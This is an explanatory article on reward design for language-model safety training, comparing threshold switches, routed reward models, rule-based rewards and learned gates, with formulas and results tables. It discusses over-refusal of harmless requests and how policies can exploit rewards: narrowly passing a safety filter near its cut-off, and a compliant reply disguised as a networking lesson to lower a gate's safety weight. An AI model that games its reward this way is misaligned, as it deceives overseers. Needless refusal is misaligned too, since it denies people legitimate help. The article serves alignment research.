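A policy in training can also learn to exploit the jump. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, describe the same problem in models trained to get past a safety filter. Such training favours outputs that only just pass, and the filter makes most of its mistakes near its cut-off. Under Llama 2's rule, a response to an untagged prompt needs a safety score of only 0.15 to earn a high reward, and any further improvement in safety adds nothing to the reward.

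The rule also ranks the blunt recommendation of the pills above the empty but harmless reply, because a flagged response keeps its safety score as its reward, and 0.14 is more than 0.08. This error can happen only when the safe reply has a helpfulness score below 0.15. Bare refusals often score that low, so the error is most likely on a harmful prompt that Meta forgot to tag, which is where the threshold is supposed to help. Subtracting a large constant from the logit of every flagged response on an untagged prompt would fix the order but enlarge the jump at 0.15.

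Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of Llama 2's chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts in the reinforcement learning stage and one without. The version trained with them scored higher on safety, with fewer very low scores, and about the same on helpfulness. However, these scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the paper does not compare switching between the two scores with using a weighted sum of them, so it is hard to say how much the switching rule contributed.

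### Routing without a threshold

DeepSeek used a simpler switch for R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each general query belongs to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the dataset determines which reward model scores the response.

| | Safety queries | Helpfulness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the reward model | 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled safe or unsafe | 66,000 pairs of responses |
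| Training method | Classify each response by itself | Rank the two responses |
| What the reward model scores | The reasoning and the final answer | The final answer only |

DeepSeek used an earlier model, V3, to judge each helpfulness pair four times with the responses in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference in average score. It also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

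Scoring the reasoning for safety keeps a model from earning the top score when it works out a harmful answer in full and refuses only in its last sentence. For helpfulness, DeepSeek scored only the final answer to avoid interfering with how the model reasons.

Omitting the threshold avoids a sudden jump but leaves helpfulness queries without a safety check. If someone files a harmful prompt in the helpfulness dataset, the reward model will favour a useful answer to it.

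Safety queries have a different weakness. The labels do not distinguish a refusal that explains itself from a bare "I can't help". Small differences between their scores can still affect training, because R1's version of GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The advantage A_i determines how strongly training reinforces response i. Three safe refusals with scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as if their scores were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. When every response is safe, the policy may therefore be learning from noise in the classifier's confidence. R1's total reward also includes terms for format and for keeping to one language, which would weaken this effect.

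DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. That stage also rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic, so R1's overall performance cannot be used to judge how well the routing worked.

### Does a switch improve the trade-off?

A direct test comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason about safety before answering. They call their method TARS. On harmful prompts, a moderation tool gives the answer a score from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of harm, such as harassment and violence. The reward depends on the highest of these scores, m:

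$$r_s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m<0.1\\ 1-m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On ordinary and borderline prompts, the reward comes from a general preference model, which scores how well the answer completes the task. A response that breaks the required format gets zero on either kind of prompt.

When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts with the safety reward, the reward soon levelled off and the responses became much shorter. The model also began to refuse harmless requests. This is unsurprising, since a blank reply or an irrelevant sentence has no harmful content and earns the full reward of 1 under the formula. Adding harmless prompts with their own reward made the model reason at length again.

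The researchers then used the preference model on harmful prompts as well, so that a single reward covered all prompts. They measured how often each model resisted four kinds of jailbreak, which are attempts to trick a model into giving unsafe answers, and how often it answered XSTest's borderline prompts. For a given level of safety, the model with split rewards was about as willing to answer as the model with a single reward.

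Splitting the rewards gave a wider range of trade-offs, including safer models that refused more often. Kim and colleagues reasonably recommend splitting them on these grounds, but their result does not support the claim that switching makes a model safer without making it less helpful. A good general preference model may already score refusals higher on harmful prompts and answers higher on harmless ones, in which case switching would add little.

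They produced this range by varying the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% of the 2,000 training prompts. With a larger share, the model became safer but also refused more and reasoned less. The share of harmful prompts therefore acts much like a safety weight. A switched reward has no weight in its formula, but the developer still has to decide how much safety training to do, and that decision applies to the whole model.

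The kind of harmless prompt matters too. Including borderline prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look toxic, reduced refusals without making the model less safe. This benefit appeared when at least half the training prompts were harmful. Policies, like reward models, seem to need examples of alarming phrases with innocent meanings.

### Scoring refusals instead of safety

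If the label already indicates whether to refuse, a developer can skip the safety model and check only whether the policy refused. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, do this by matching the answer against a list of stock refusals such as "Sorry, I can't comply". Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the reward is:

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
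| Refusal | A fixed bonus | A fixed penalty of the same size |
| Answer | 0 | 0, plus a bonus if it is more helpful than average |

The helpfulness bonus depends on how far an answer's score is above the average for its group. Answers below the average get a bonus of 0 rather than a negative one, so a mediocre answer still scores higher than a refusal. Zhang and colleagues report large improvements in fewer than 200 training steps.

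The method needs only one label per prompt, but the reward depends heavily on that label. A model asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi might suggest asking the neighbour for a guest password. That reply is safe and useful, but without one of the stock phrases it earns no more than full compliance would. The problem is worse for dual-use prompts. If the car-theft question is labelled harmless, the detailed guide beats the broad overview when it is more helpful, and if the question is labelled harmful, both receive the same reward.

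*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) scores refusal only on harmless prompts. A language model rates the answer's degree of refusal from 0 to 10, and the reward falls from 1 to 0 as the rating rises. On harmful prompts, half the reward depends on the safety of the final answer and half on the reasoning. The reasoning scores higher if it is safe throughout and if it recognises the problem early. For example, if the model recognises the problem in the third of 20 sentences, its reasoning score is multiplied by 0.9. If it never recognises the problem, its reasoning score is zero.

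They trained two models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals:

| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Helpfulness on hard borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 79.8% → 95.4% | 67.6% → 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 64.0% → 95.0% | 97.8% → 96.8% |

The smaller model improved on both measures, while the larger one became much safer and lost almost no helpfulness. A switched reward can therefore produce a model that is both safe and willing to answer. It is less clear that the switch is responsible, because Zhou and colleagues kept it in every version they compared and varied only the reward for harmful prompts.

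### Keeping safety in the reward on harmless prompts

A newer rule checks safety on every prompt without a threshold. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give each response separate scores for safety S, utility U and honesty O. They call the result a category-aware reward:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases} S & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful}\\[2pt] \min\!\left(S,\ \dfrac{S+U+O}{3}\right) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless}\end{cases}$$

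A response in the wrong format gets a reward of zero. Taking the minimum keeps a refusal from earning a high reward for safety alone, because the refusal's low utility lowers the average. An unsafe answer can't earn a high reward for utility alone either, since the reward never exceeds the safety score.

The effect is easier to see with only two scores. The minimum of S and the average of S and H is simply S when safety is the lower score, and the average when helpfulness is. Applied to the three replies about sleep, this simplified rule gives a sensible order:

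| Reply | Llama 2's rule, untagged prompt | Minimum rule, harmless label |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the pills | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Recommends them in softer words | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| "Everyone sleeps differently." | 0.08 | 0.49 |

A change of 0.02 in the safety score now changes the reward by 0.02, and the harmless reply comes first. But errors in the safety score also affect the reward again. The answer about killing a Python process (S = 0.5, H = 0.9) and the refusal (S = 0.9, H = 0.1) both get 0.5. A plain switch to the helpfulness score would put the answer well ahead, so a developer who trusts the labels more than the safety score may prefer it.

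This reward is part of a larger method, called Beacon, which also deals with harmful prompts where every response in a GRPO group gets the same safety score and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. With G responses, each safe with probability p, the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe ones is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

If a policy responds safely 5% of the time, only about 34% of groups of eight responses will contain both safe and unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues found that half the groups were entirely unsafe in their first experiments, which used a reward of 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones. To fix this, they also train the policy to imitate a safe reference response on each harmful prompt, alongside the usual reinforcement learning.

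This reduced unsafe responses, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.2% to 14.4%. The researchers then tested two ways of reducing over-refusal in a model with 8 billion parameters. One was the category-aware reward, and the other was an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only, which leaves the policy free to change on harmful ones.

| Added to training | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14.4% |
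| Extra KL penalty on harmless prompts | 7.8% |
| Category-aware reward | 6.6% |
| Both | 1.2% |

The reward alone cut over-refusal by more than half, and average safety error did not get worse. This is good evidence that rewarding usefulness on harmless prompts is better than rewarding safety everywhere. But a safety-only reward is a weak baseline, and the experiment does not compare the switch with a well-chosen weighted sum. The penalty did nearly as well without changing the reward, so a developer can also use prompt labels to decide how far the policy may move.

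With neither addition, the paper reports an average safety error of 2.36%. Its averages elsewhere cover four tests, including over-refusal on XSTest, and a 14.4% rate on that test would bring the average to at least 3.6%. Either the ablation's average covers something else or one of the numbers is wrong.

### When the label reverses the reward

Ball and Haupt tried a use of prompt labels that made their models worse. They study systems in which a safety classifier screens every response and replaces the ones it considers unsafe with a refusal. The classifier gives each response a probability t of being unsafe and blocks it at 0.5 or above. Since it makes most of its mistakes near 0.5, their main method adds a reward for staying away from that point in either direction:

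$$R = u(x,y) + |t(x,y)-0.5|$$

where u is a helpfulness score. A clearly safe response passes the filter, and a clearly unsafe one gets caught. Across four models, this lowered harmfulness every time and caused no statistically significant loss of helpfulness. A version without u also lowered harmfulness in all four, although the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, began to refuse almost everything.

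The researchers then let the prompt determine the direction. With t_p as the classifier's probability that the prompt is unsafe, the reward became

$$R = \text{sgn}\big(t_p(x)-0.5\big)\,\big(t(x,y)-0.5\big)$$

where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. On a safe prompt, this rewards safe responses as usual. On an unsafe prompt it rewards unsafe responses, in the hope that the policy will write something so obviously unsafe that the filter cannot miss it.

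The wifi request shows how far this is from an ordinary switch. Suppose the classifier marks the prompt as unsafe, a refusal has t = 0.05, and compliance has t = 0.95:

| Reward | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary switch, with S = 1 − t | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Distance from 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sign set by the prompt | −0.45 | 0.45 |

GPT-4.1 judged the output of the whole system, filter included, before and after training with this last reward:

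| Model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 → 1.88 | 0.27 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 → 2.48 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 → 2.41 | 0.07 → 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 → 2.52 | 0.14 → 0.27 |

Helpfulness fell in all four models and harmfulness rose in three. Ball and Haupt read the responses and found that the models refused unsafe requests less often and wrote more explicit harmful answers, some of which the filter missed. The filter also blocked more responses overall, and a blocked response gets the lowest helpfulness score.

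An ordinary switch uses the label to choose between the safety and helpfulness scores, and never rewards the policy for being unsafe. This experiment instead used the label to penalize safety on unsafe prompts, which left the filter as the only protection. The result is a good reason not to reverse the sign of a safety score, but not evidence against switching between two scores.

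## Rules that set the ranking for each kind of request

A switch selects which score to use for each prompt, but the developer still relies on that score to rank the responses correctly. The developer can instead specify the ranking directly. For each kind of request, the developer decides which responses are ideal, poorer or unacceptable, then fits the reward until it ranks them that way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this. The company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

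One motive was trouble with human annotators. When they ranked replies to people who mentioned self-harm, for example, some preferred replies that gave a US crisis line number, which doesn't help someone in another country. Correcting a habit like this often means relabelling the data.

### From a written policy to a ranking

OpenAI starts with two documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy gives each category a desired response type. (These are policies in the everyday sense of written rules, not the model in training.)

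| Response type | Requests | Ideal | Poorer | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Ordinary and borderline ones, such as classifying offensive text | A complete, accurate answer | A partial answer | A refusal |
| Refuse with empathy | Someone talks of harming themselves | An apology that acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help | The same, with a crisis line for the wrong country | Judging the person, or giving methods |
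| Refuse briefly | Criminal advice, hate speech | A short apology and a statement that the model can't help | A refusal with a flaw in its style | Compliance |

A language model, the grader, then judges each response against 21 simple propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "provides a complete and accurate response". The score for each proposition is the grader's probability of answering yes. Mu and colleagues found that language models are more accurate on narrow questions like these than when they rate a response against a long policy. They used a model trained only to be helpful as the grader because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

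### One refusal, two rankings

The propositions stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the response type determines how they count. This table applies the paper's simplified rules to four kinds of response:

| | Brief refusal | Scolding refusal | Vague answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | Yes | No | No | No |
| States that it can't help | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judges the user | No | Yes | No | No |
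| Complies at least in part | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complete and accurate | No | No | No | Yes |
| **How do I kill a Python process?** (comply) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Poorer | Ideal |
| **Help me get into my neighbour's wifi** (refuse briefly) | Ideal | Poorer | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

"I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" gets identical judgements on both prompts, but it ranks last for the first prompt and top for the second. The developer states this reversal explicitly in the rules, whereas a reward model that gives a single safety score would have to learn it from examples.

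The full system is somewhat stricter. It treats scolding as unacceptable when the model should refuse, and it puts disallowed content in a separate bottom class for all three response types.

### Fitting the rule reward

The judgements enter a weighted sum, which OpenAI adds to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

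Each feature φᵢ is the probability that a proposition is true or that the response belongs to one of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The response type determines which features apply. Compliance uses 18 features, a brief refusal uses 20, and an empathetic refusal uses 23.

To fit the weights wᵢ, OpenAI used a language model to write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a brief refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. The rules supply the correct order, and the fitting minimises a hinge loss over pairs in which response y_a should beat y_b:

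$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D}\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

The loss for a pair is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives compliance a score of 2 and a refusal a score of −1 on both prompts. For the Python question, compliance leads by 3, so the loss is zero even without the rule term. For the wifi request, the loss starts at 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and reaches zero only when the rule term raises the refusal's score relative to compliance by at least 4.

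There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. The choice of grader matters far more. With the largest grader, a worse response outranked the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons on prompts that called for a brief refusal and 1.5% on prompts that called for compliance. With the smallest, the figures were 5.2% and 32.7%. Over-refusal fell with larger graders while safety stayed about the same, so a weak grader mainly harms answers to legitimate requests.

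### Comparison with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three chat models of roughly GPT-4's size, one trained only on helpfulness data, one also trained on human safety comparisons, and one trained with the rule-based reward. The first two columns report the judgments of researchers who didn't know which model had written each response. The other two report scores based on the grader's propositions, for responses to borderline prompts from XSTest and unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

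| Training | No disallowed content | Safe prompts answered | XSTest prompts answered | WildChat: no disallowed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 96.0% |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal that came with human safety data, but they also reduced safety somewhat. OpenAI sums up the first two columns with an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for human data and 95.8 for helpfulness only. This score weights both kinds of error equally, so the helpfulness-only model beats the one with human safety data even though it produced disallowed content on nearly a third of the WildChat prompts. A developer who considers unsafe compliance much worse than needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human data.

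The first version of the human-data baseline refused every safe prompt in the test set. Only a third of the examples for safe prompts included a badly ranked refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance caused the failure even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added refusals to the safe examples by hand and retrained the model, and the table shows this corrected version. More careful data collection might narrow the gap further, but rules avoid this problem because they penalise any needless refusal the policy produces, even if no annotator ever saw a similar example.

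Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusal in a mid-sized model by 16 points, so rules can correct an overcautious reward model as well as a permissive one.

### When helpfulness outweighs the rules

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that helpfulness can outweigh safety in a weighted sum. This can happen even with fitted rules, because the total reward adds the rule term to a helpfulness score. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so the rule term has a fixed maximum, while a helpfulness score usually has none. In the wifi example, the rules favour the refusal by 4, which gives it a total of 3 against 2 for compliance. If the policy later finds a compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 4, that answer scores higher than the refusal, 4 to 3. Fitting on four synthetic responses per prompt can't rule this out.

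OpenAI deliberately kept the rule term modest so that the rules would enforce the safety preferences without affecting the final score more than necessary. The helpfulness model could then still guide matters such as writing style. Two experiments with mid-sized models indicate the size of this tradeoff. In one, the researchers dropped the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts. In the other, they replaced the fitted weights with equally spaced ones, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and multiplied these by 10.

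| Reward on safety-related prompts | No disallowed content | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted rules and helpfulness | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Rules only | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Hand-set rules and helpfulness | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Hand-set rules × 10 and helpfulness | 98.6% | 87.7% |

(The paper's appendix seems to have swapped these two column headings. The order here agrees with its text.)

The model was no safer without a helpfulness score, even though nothing could then outweigh the rules. Some unsafe responses therefore probably remained mainly for another reason. Larger hand-set weights did make the model safer, but it also refused more legitimate requests, so setting the size of the rule term involves the same trade-off as setting a safety weight.

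The guide suggests subtracting a large penalty whenever the safety score falls below a threshold. In OpenAI's later safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues instead multiply the safety and helpfulness scores, so a fully unsafe response gets zero reward however helpful it is.

### Fixed points for safety and compliance

Fitting is optional. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, adopt the style of OpenAI's rules but award fixed numbers of points. Their model can look up safety rules in a separate document when it suspects a problem, and then decide whether they apply. The reward is

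$$R = P_h\,P_f\,(R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

R_s is for safety and R_c for compliance. The other terms deal with the lookup: P_h cancels the reward if the model pretends to have consulted the rules, P_f penalises a broken format, and P_r subtracts 0.4 for each faulty lookup. On a harmful prompt, a safe response earns 1.5 and an unsafe one earns 0. On a borderline prompt, which the paper calls sensitive, safety earns 0.5 and compliance earns 1.0. With no penalties, the totals are:

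| Response | Harmful prompt | Borderline prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe answer | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe answer | 0 | 1.0 |

On a borderline prompt, a needless refusal earns partial credit, though simply switching to the helpfulness score would not guarantee this. On a harmful prompt, a bare refusal ties with a safe reply that makes a useful suggestion, such as asking the neighbour for a guest password.

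Under the paper's reward, an unsafe answer to a borderline prompt surprisingly outranks a refusal. The unsafe answer earns only the compliance points (c = 1.0) and the refusal earns only the safety points (s = 0.5), so the refusal would rank higher only if s > c. Swapping the two values would put the unsafe answer last and leave the safe answer at 1.5, but a needless refusal would then score only 0.5 below the safe answer instead of 1.0.

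This does little harm on a request about a Python process, which rarely has an unsafe answer. It would matter for dual-use prompts with the same label. A usable guide to car theft would score lower than a broad overview but higher than a refusal, so if the policy produced only guides and refusals, training would reinforce the guides.

Training by Wang and colleagues took three Qwen3 models to about 99% on safety. The last column below leaves out OR-Bench, because the borderline training prompts came from the same collection:

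| Model size | Safe responses | Over-refusal, five tests | Over-refusal without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 65.7% → 98.9% | 6.0% → 6.0% | 2.6% → 6.0% |
| 8 billion | 68.9% → 99.0% | 5.1% → 4.3% | 2.6% → 4.1% |
| 14 billion | 73.8% → 98.6% | 5.9% → 5.8% | 3.5% → 5.5% |

On the paper's own average, the models became much safer without refusing more. Over-refusal rose but stayed low on the four tests from other sources. The safety figures may also overstate how safe the models are, because the same classifier, Qwen3Guard, awarded the points in training and judged the final responses.

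The reward accounts for only part of the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, the models learned to imitate examples of looking up and applying the rules. When the researchers left out both the imitation and the lookup and trained with only the reward for safety and compliance, the models scored more than 10 points lower on safety at all three sizes.

Another of their experiments shows how sensitive training is to the exact reward values. The 4-billion-parameter model consulted the rules too often, so they subtracted 0.1 from the reward for a lookup on a borderline prompt. Within 50 steps, the model stopped looking anything up on those prompts, probably because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which magnifies small differences.

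### What the rules depend on

An advantage of rules is that a developer can read and change them. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, a brief refusal should contain nothing extra, so one that suggests a guest password is less than ideal. A year later, the company preferred refusals that offer alternatives. Making that change in a rule-based reward means editing one requirement, checking the grader and refitting the weights. If the reward were learned from human comparisons, the developer might have to discard data and collect more. Either way, the chat model has to be trained again.

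Someone also has to write the policy, which Mu and colleagues leave to others as outside the scope of their method. They had to tune the grader's instructions by hand against 518 labelled responses. They acknowledge that rules suit tasks with clear criteria better than subjective ones such as writing a good essay, and recommend using rules for what is easy to state and human preferences for the rest. They give similar advice about the risk that a biased grader will pass on its biases.

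The rules also depend on the prompt being labelled correctly. OpenAI assigned labels automatically, and people disagreed with 15% of the "comply" labels, 10% of the "refuse briefly" labels and 4% of the "refuse with empathy" labels. When a harmful prompt is wrongly labelled "comply", a dangerous answer still ranks last if the grader recognises it as disallowed content. The rules have no similar safeguard when a legitimate prompt is labelled "refuse briefly", and they class a full answer as unacceptable however harmless it is.

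Even with the right label, one ranking per response type can be too coarse. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write grading guidelines for each harmful prompt, including a list of safe and useful advice that a good refusal could offer. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) selects the most relevant rules for each pair of responses, and *ENCORE* (2025) gives more weight to the most reliable rules.

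Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, tested finer rules directly, on models that act through tools such as web search. Their simple baseline has one rule for each of three prompt types: use a tool on a benign task, use only safe tools on a sensitive one, and refuse a harmful one without using any. The alternative is a checklist for each task, with separate checks on the tools, their inputs, the final response and its helpfulness.

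| Model | Average risk: untrained, simple rules, checklist | Tool-use accuracy: untrained, simple rules, checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 52.7%, 24.2%, 15.9% | 83.7%, 80.8%, 79.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 54.8%, 26.4%, 24.8% | 85.3%, 81.2%, 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1%, 24.6%, 28.2% | 68.4%, 0%, 71.0% |

The checklist made the smaller Qwen model considerably safer than the simple rules did, but the larger one only slightly safer. Loye and colleagues suspect that coarse rules encourage overcautious refusal. The Qwen results offer little support for this, since tool-use accuracy was about the same with either reward, though that test doesn't measure refusals of borderline requests. The strongest evidence for finer rules comes from GLM-4.7-Flash, which broke down in all three training runs with the simple rules, repeating text or failing to call tools. Its lower risk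 score is therefore weak evidence that it became safer.

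## Weights learned from the prompt

Rules cover only the kinds of request that a developer thought to write down. A gate is a small network that reads the prompt and outputs a weight for each score. It learns to do this from preference data, so nobody has to label the prompt or write a ranking for its type. But the developer has to trust that the gate found the right pattern in the data.

### ArmoRM's gate

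Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that later papers still use for comparison. They kept the network of an existing reward model fixed and trained a linear layer on top that gives each response 19 scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained it on ratings rather than choices between two responses, because a choice doesn't show whether the ratings were 5 and 1 or 3 and 2.

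The gate reads the network's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins. The network computes this state anyway, so the gate adds almost no cost. It has three hidden layers and a final softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights with a sum of 1. The reward is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r'_i(x,y), \qquad g_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

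where z is the gate's raw output and r′ᵢ is a corrected version of the i-th score. With only two scores, a safety weight of 0.8 requires a raw output for safety 1.39 above the one for helpfulness. A safety weight of 0.3 requires one 0.85 below. Those two weights ranked the wifi request and the Python question correctly when no fixed weight could.

The correction deals with length. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and a sum with positive weights would inherit that bias. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each score:

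$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, a long answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.6 drops to 0.5, while a shorter one with 0.7 and 0.2 drops only to 0.6 and so scores higher. The λᵢ are the same for every prompt, and UltraFeedback's ratings cover qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness but not safety. A refusal with an explanation is longer than one without, so on harmful prompts the correction could remove some of the credit for explaining.

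In the last step the researchers trained only the gate, on ten sets of preference pairs, and left everything else fixed:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(c\,[R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)]\big)$$

The scaling factor c starts at 100 and is adjusted during training. Scaling is needed because the gaps between rewards are small. With a safety weight of 0.8, refusing the wifi request scores 0.58 and complying scores 0.50. Without scaling, the formula would give a 52% chance that people prefer the refusal, compared with over 99.9% when c = 100.

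Since the scores are fixed, the gate can lower the loss only by changing their weights. Training on a wifi pair where the refusal is preferred raises the safety weight, and training on a Python pair where the answer is preferred lowers it. The gate can fit both pairs only by giving the two prompts different safety weights.

### Why the gate ignores the response

Wang and colleagues want a large safety weight for prompts that easily trigger unsafe responses and a small one for help with mathematics. Both are facts about the request. There is also a practical reason to keep the response out. With weights that depend only on the prompt, the gap between two responses is

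$$R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,\big[r'_i(x,y_1)-r'_i(x,y_2)\big]$$

so a response can gain only by improving its scores. If the gate also read the response, the policy could gain by changing the weights. Suppose a compliant reply to the wifi request presents itself as a networking lesson, and the gate lowers the safety weight for that reply from 0.8 to 0.3. Its reward rises from 0.50 to 0.75, well above the refusal's 0.58, though the reply is no safer. During training the policy writes the response and the developer supplies the prompt, so a gate that reads only the prompt closes off this trick. Like any set of positive weights, though, it can't correct a mistake that all the scores share.

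On RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher, ArmoRM got 92.2% of the safety pairs right. The reward model that supplied its network got 87.8%. ArmoRM also scored 10.9 points higher than that model on reasoning and 2.5 points lower on easy chat. The improvement could have come from ArmoRM's gate, its 19 scores, its length correction or its extra training data. Wang and colleagues report no version with the same scores and fixed weights, so the gate's effect can't be isolated.

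ArmoRM's developers also present it as easier to interpret than an ordinary reward model. Anyone can read its 19 scores and their weights, but explaining where the scores come from is harder. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured how much each internal component of ArmoRM matters in two ways: by its direct contribution to the reward, and by the change in reward after swapping its activity between two responses. The two measures had a rank correlation of −0.03, so the first barely predicted the second.

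### Asking an annotator for the weights

ArmoRM's gate has to infer the weights from which response people preferred. Wen and colleagues ask for them directly. Their method, Pragma-VL, trains models that read images as well as text. For each question, six models write a response. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rates every response from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and picks one of five pairs of weights for the set:

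| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | The question is completely harmless |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | It is mostly harmless |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | It is in a grey area, and the responses force a trade-off |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | It clearly involves some risk |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | It asks for something dangerous, illegal or severely unethical |

The first and last rows are equivalent to switching between two scores, and the middle three cover the range between them. GPT-4o repeats the exercise five times with the responses in a different order.

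The harmlessness scale is more detailed than most. Dangerous instructions get −2, a bare refusal gets 0, and a refusal that explains the risk and suggests something better gets 2. An ordinary answer to a harmless question also gets 0. On helpfulness, a bare refusal gets −1. Applied to the two running examples, with plausible ratings, this gives:

| Weight on harmlessness | Wifi: compliance (H = 2, S = −2) | Wifi: bare refusal (−1, 0) | Wifi: refusal with alternatives (0, 2) | Python: answer (2, 0) | Python: refusal (−1, 0) |
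|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

At a weight of 0.5, compliance ranks above the bare refusal. At 0.7, the responses are in the right order for both prompts, so a fixed weight would be enough with ratings this accurate.

Varying the weight still matters for finer choices. On an ordinary question, an excellent but slightly rude answer (2, −1) beats a polite but less helpful one (1, 0) only when the weight on harmlessness is below 0.5. A developer may well prefer the excellent answer there but still want a weight of 0.7 on the wifi request.

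### Shifting the weights towards agreement

Taking the most common choice of weights produced a lopsided set of labels, and a reward model trained on them tended to settle on one fixed pair. Wen and colleagues therefore adjust the weights according to how much the five ratings vary. The adjustment moves them part of the way towards a target:

$$W_{\text{final}} = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{target}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

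The step α is random, between 0 and 1, and tends to be larger when one kind of rating varies much more than the other. The target depends on which kind varies more:

| Original weights favour | Helpfulness ratings vary more | Harmlessness ratings vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Equal weights | All weight on helpfulness |
| Harmlessness | All weight on harmlessness | Equal weights |

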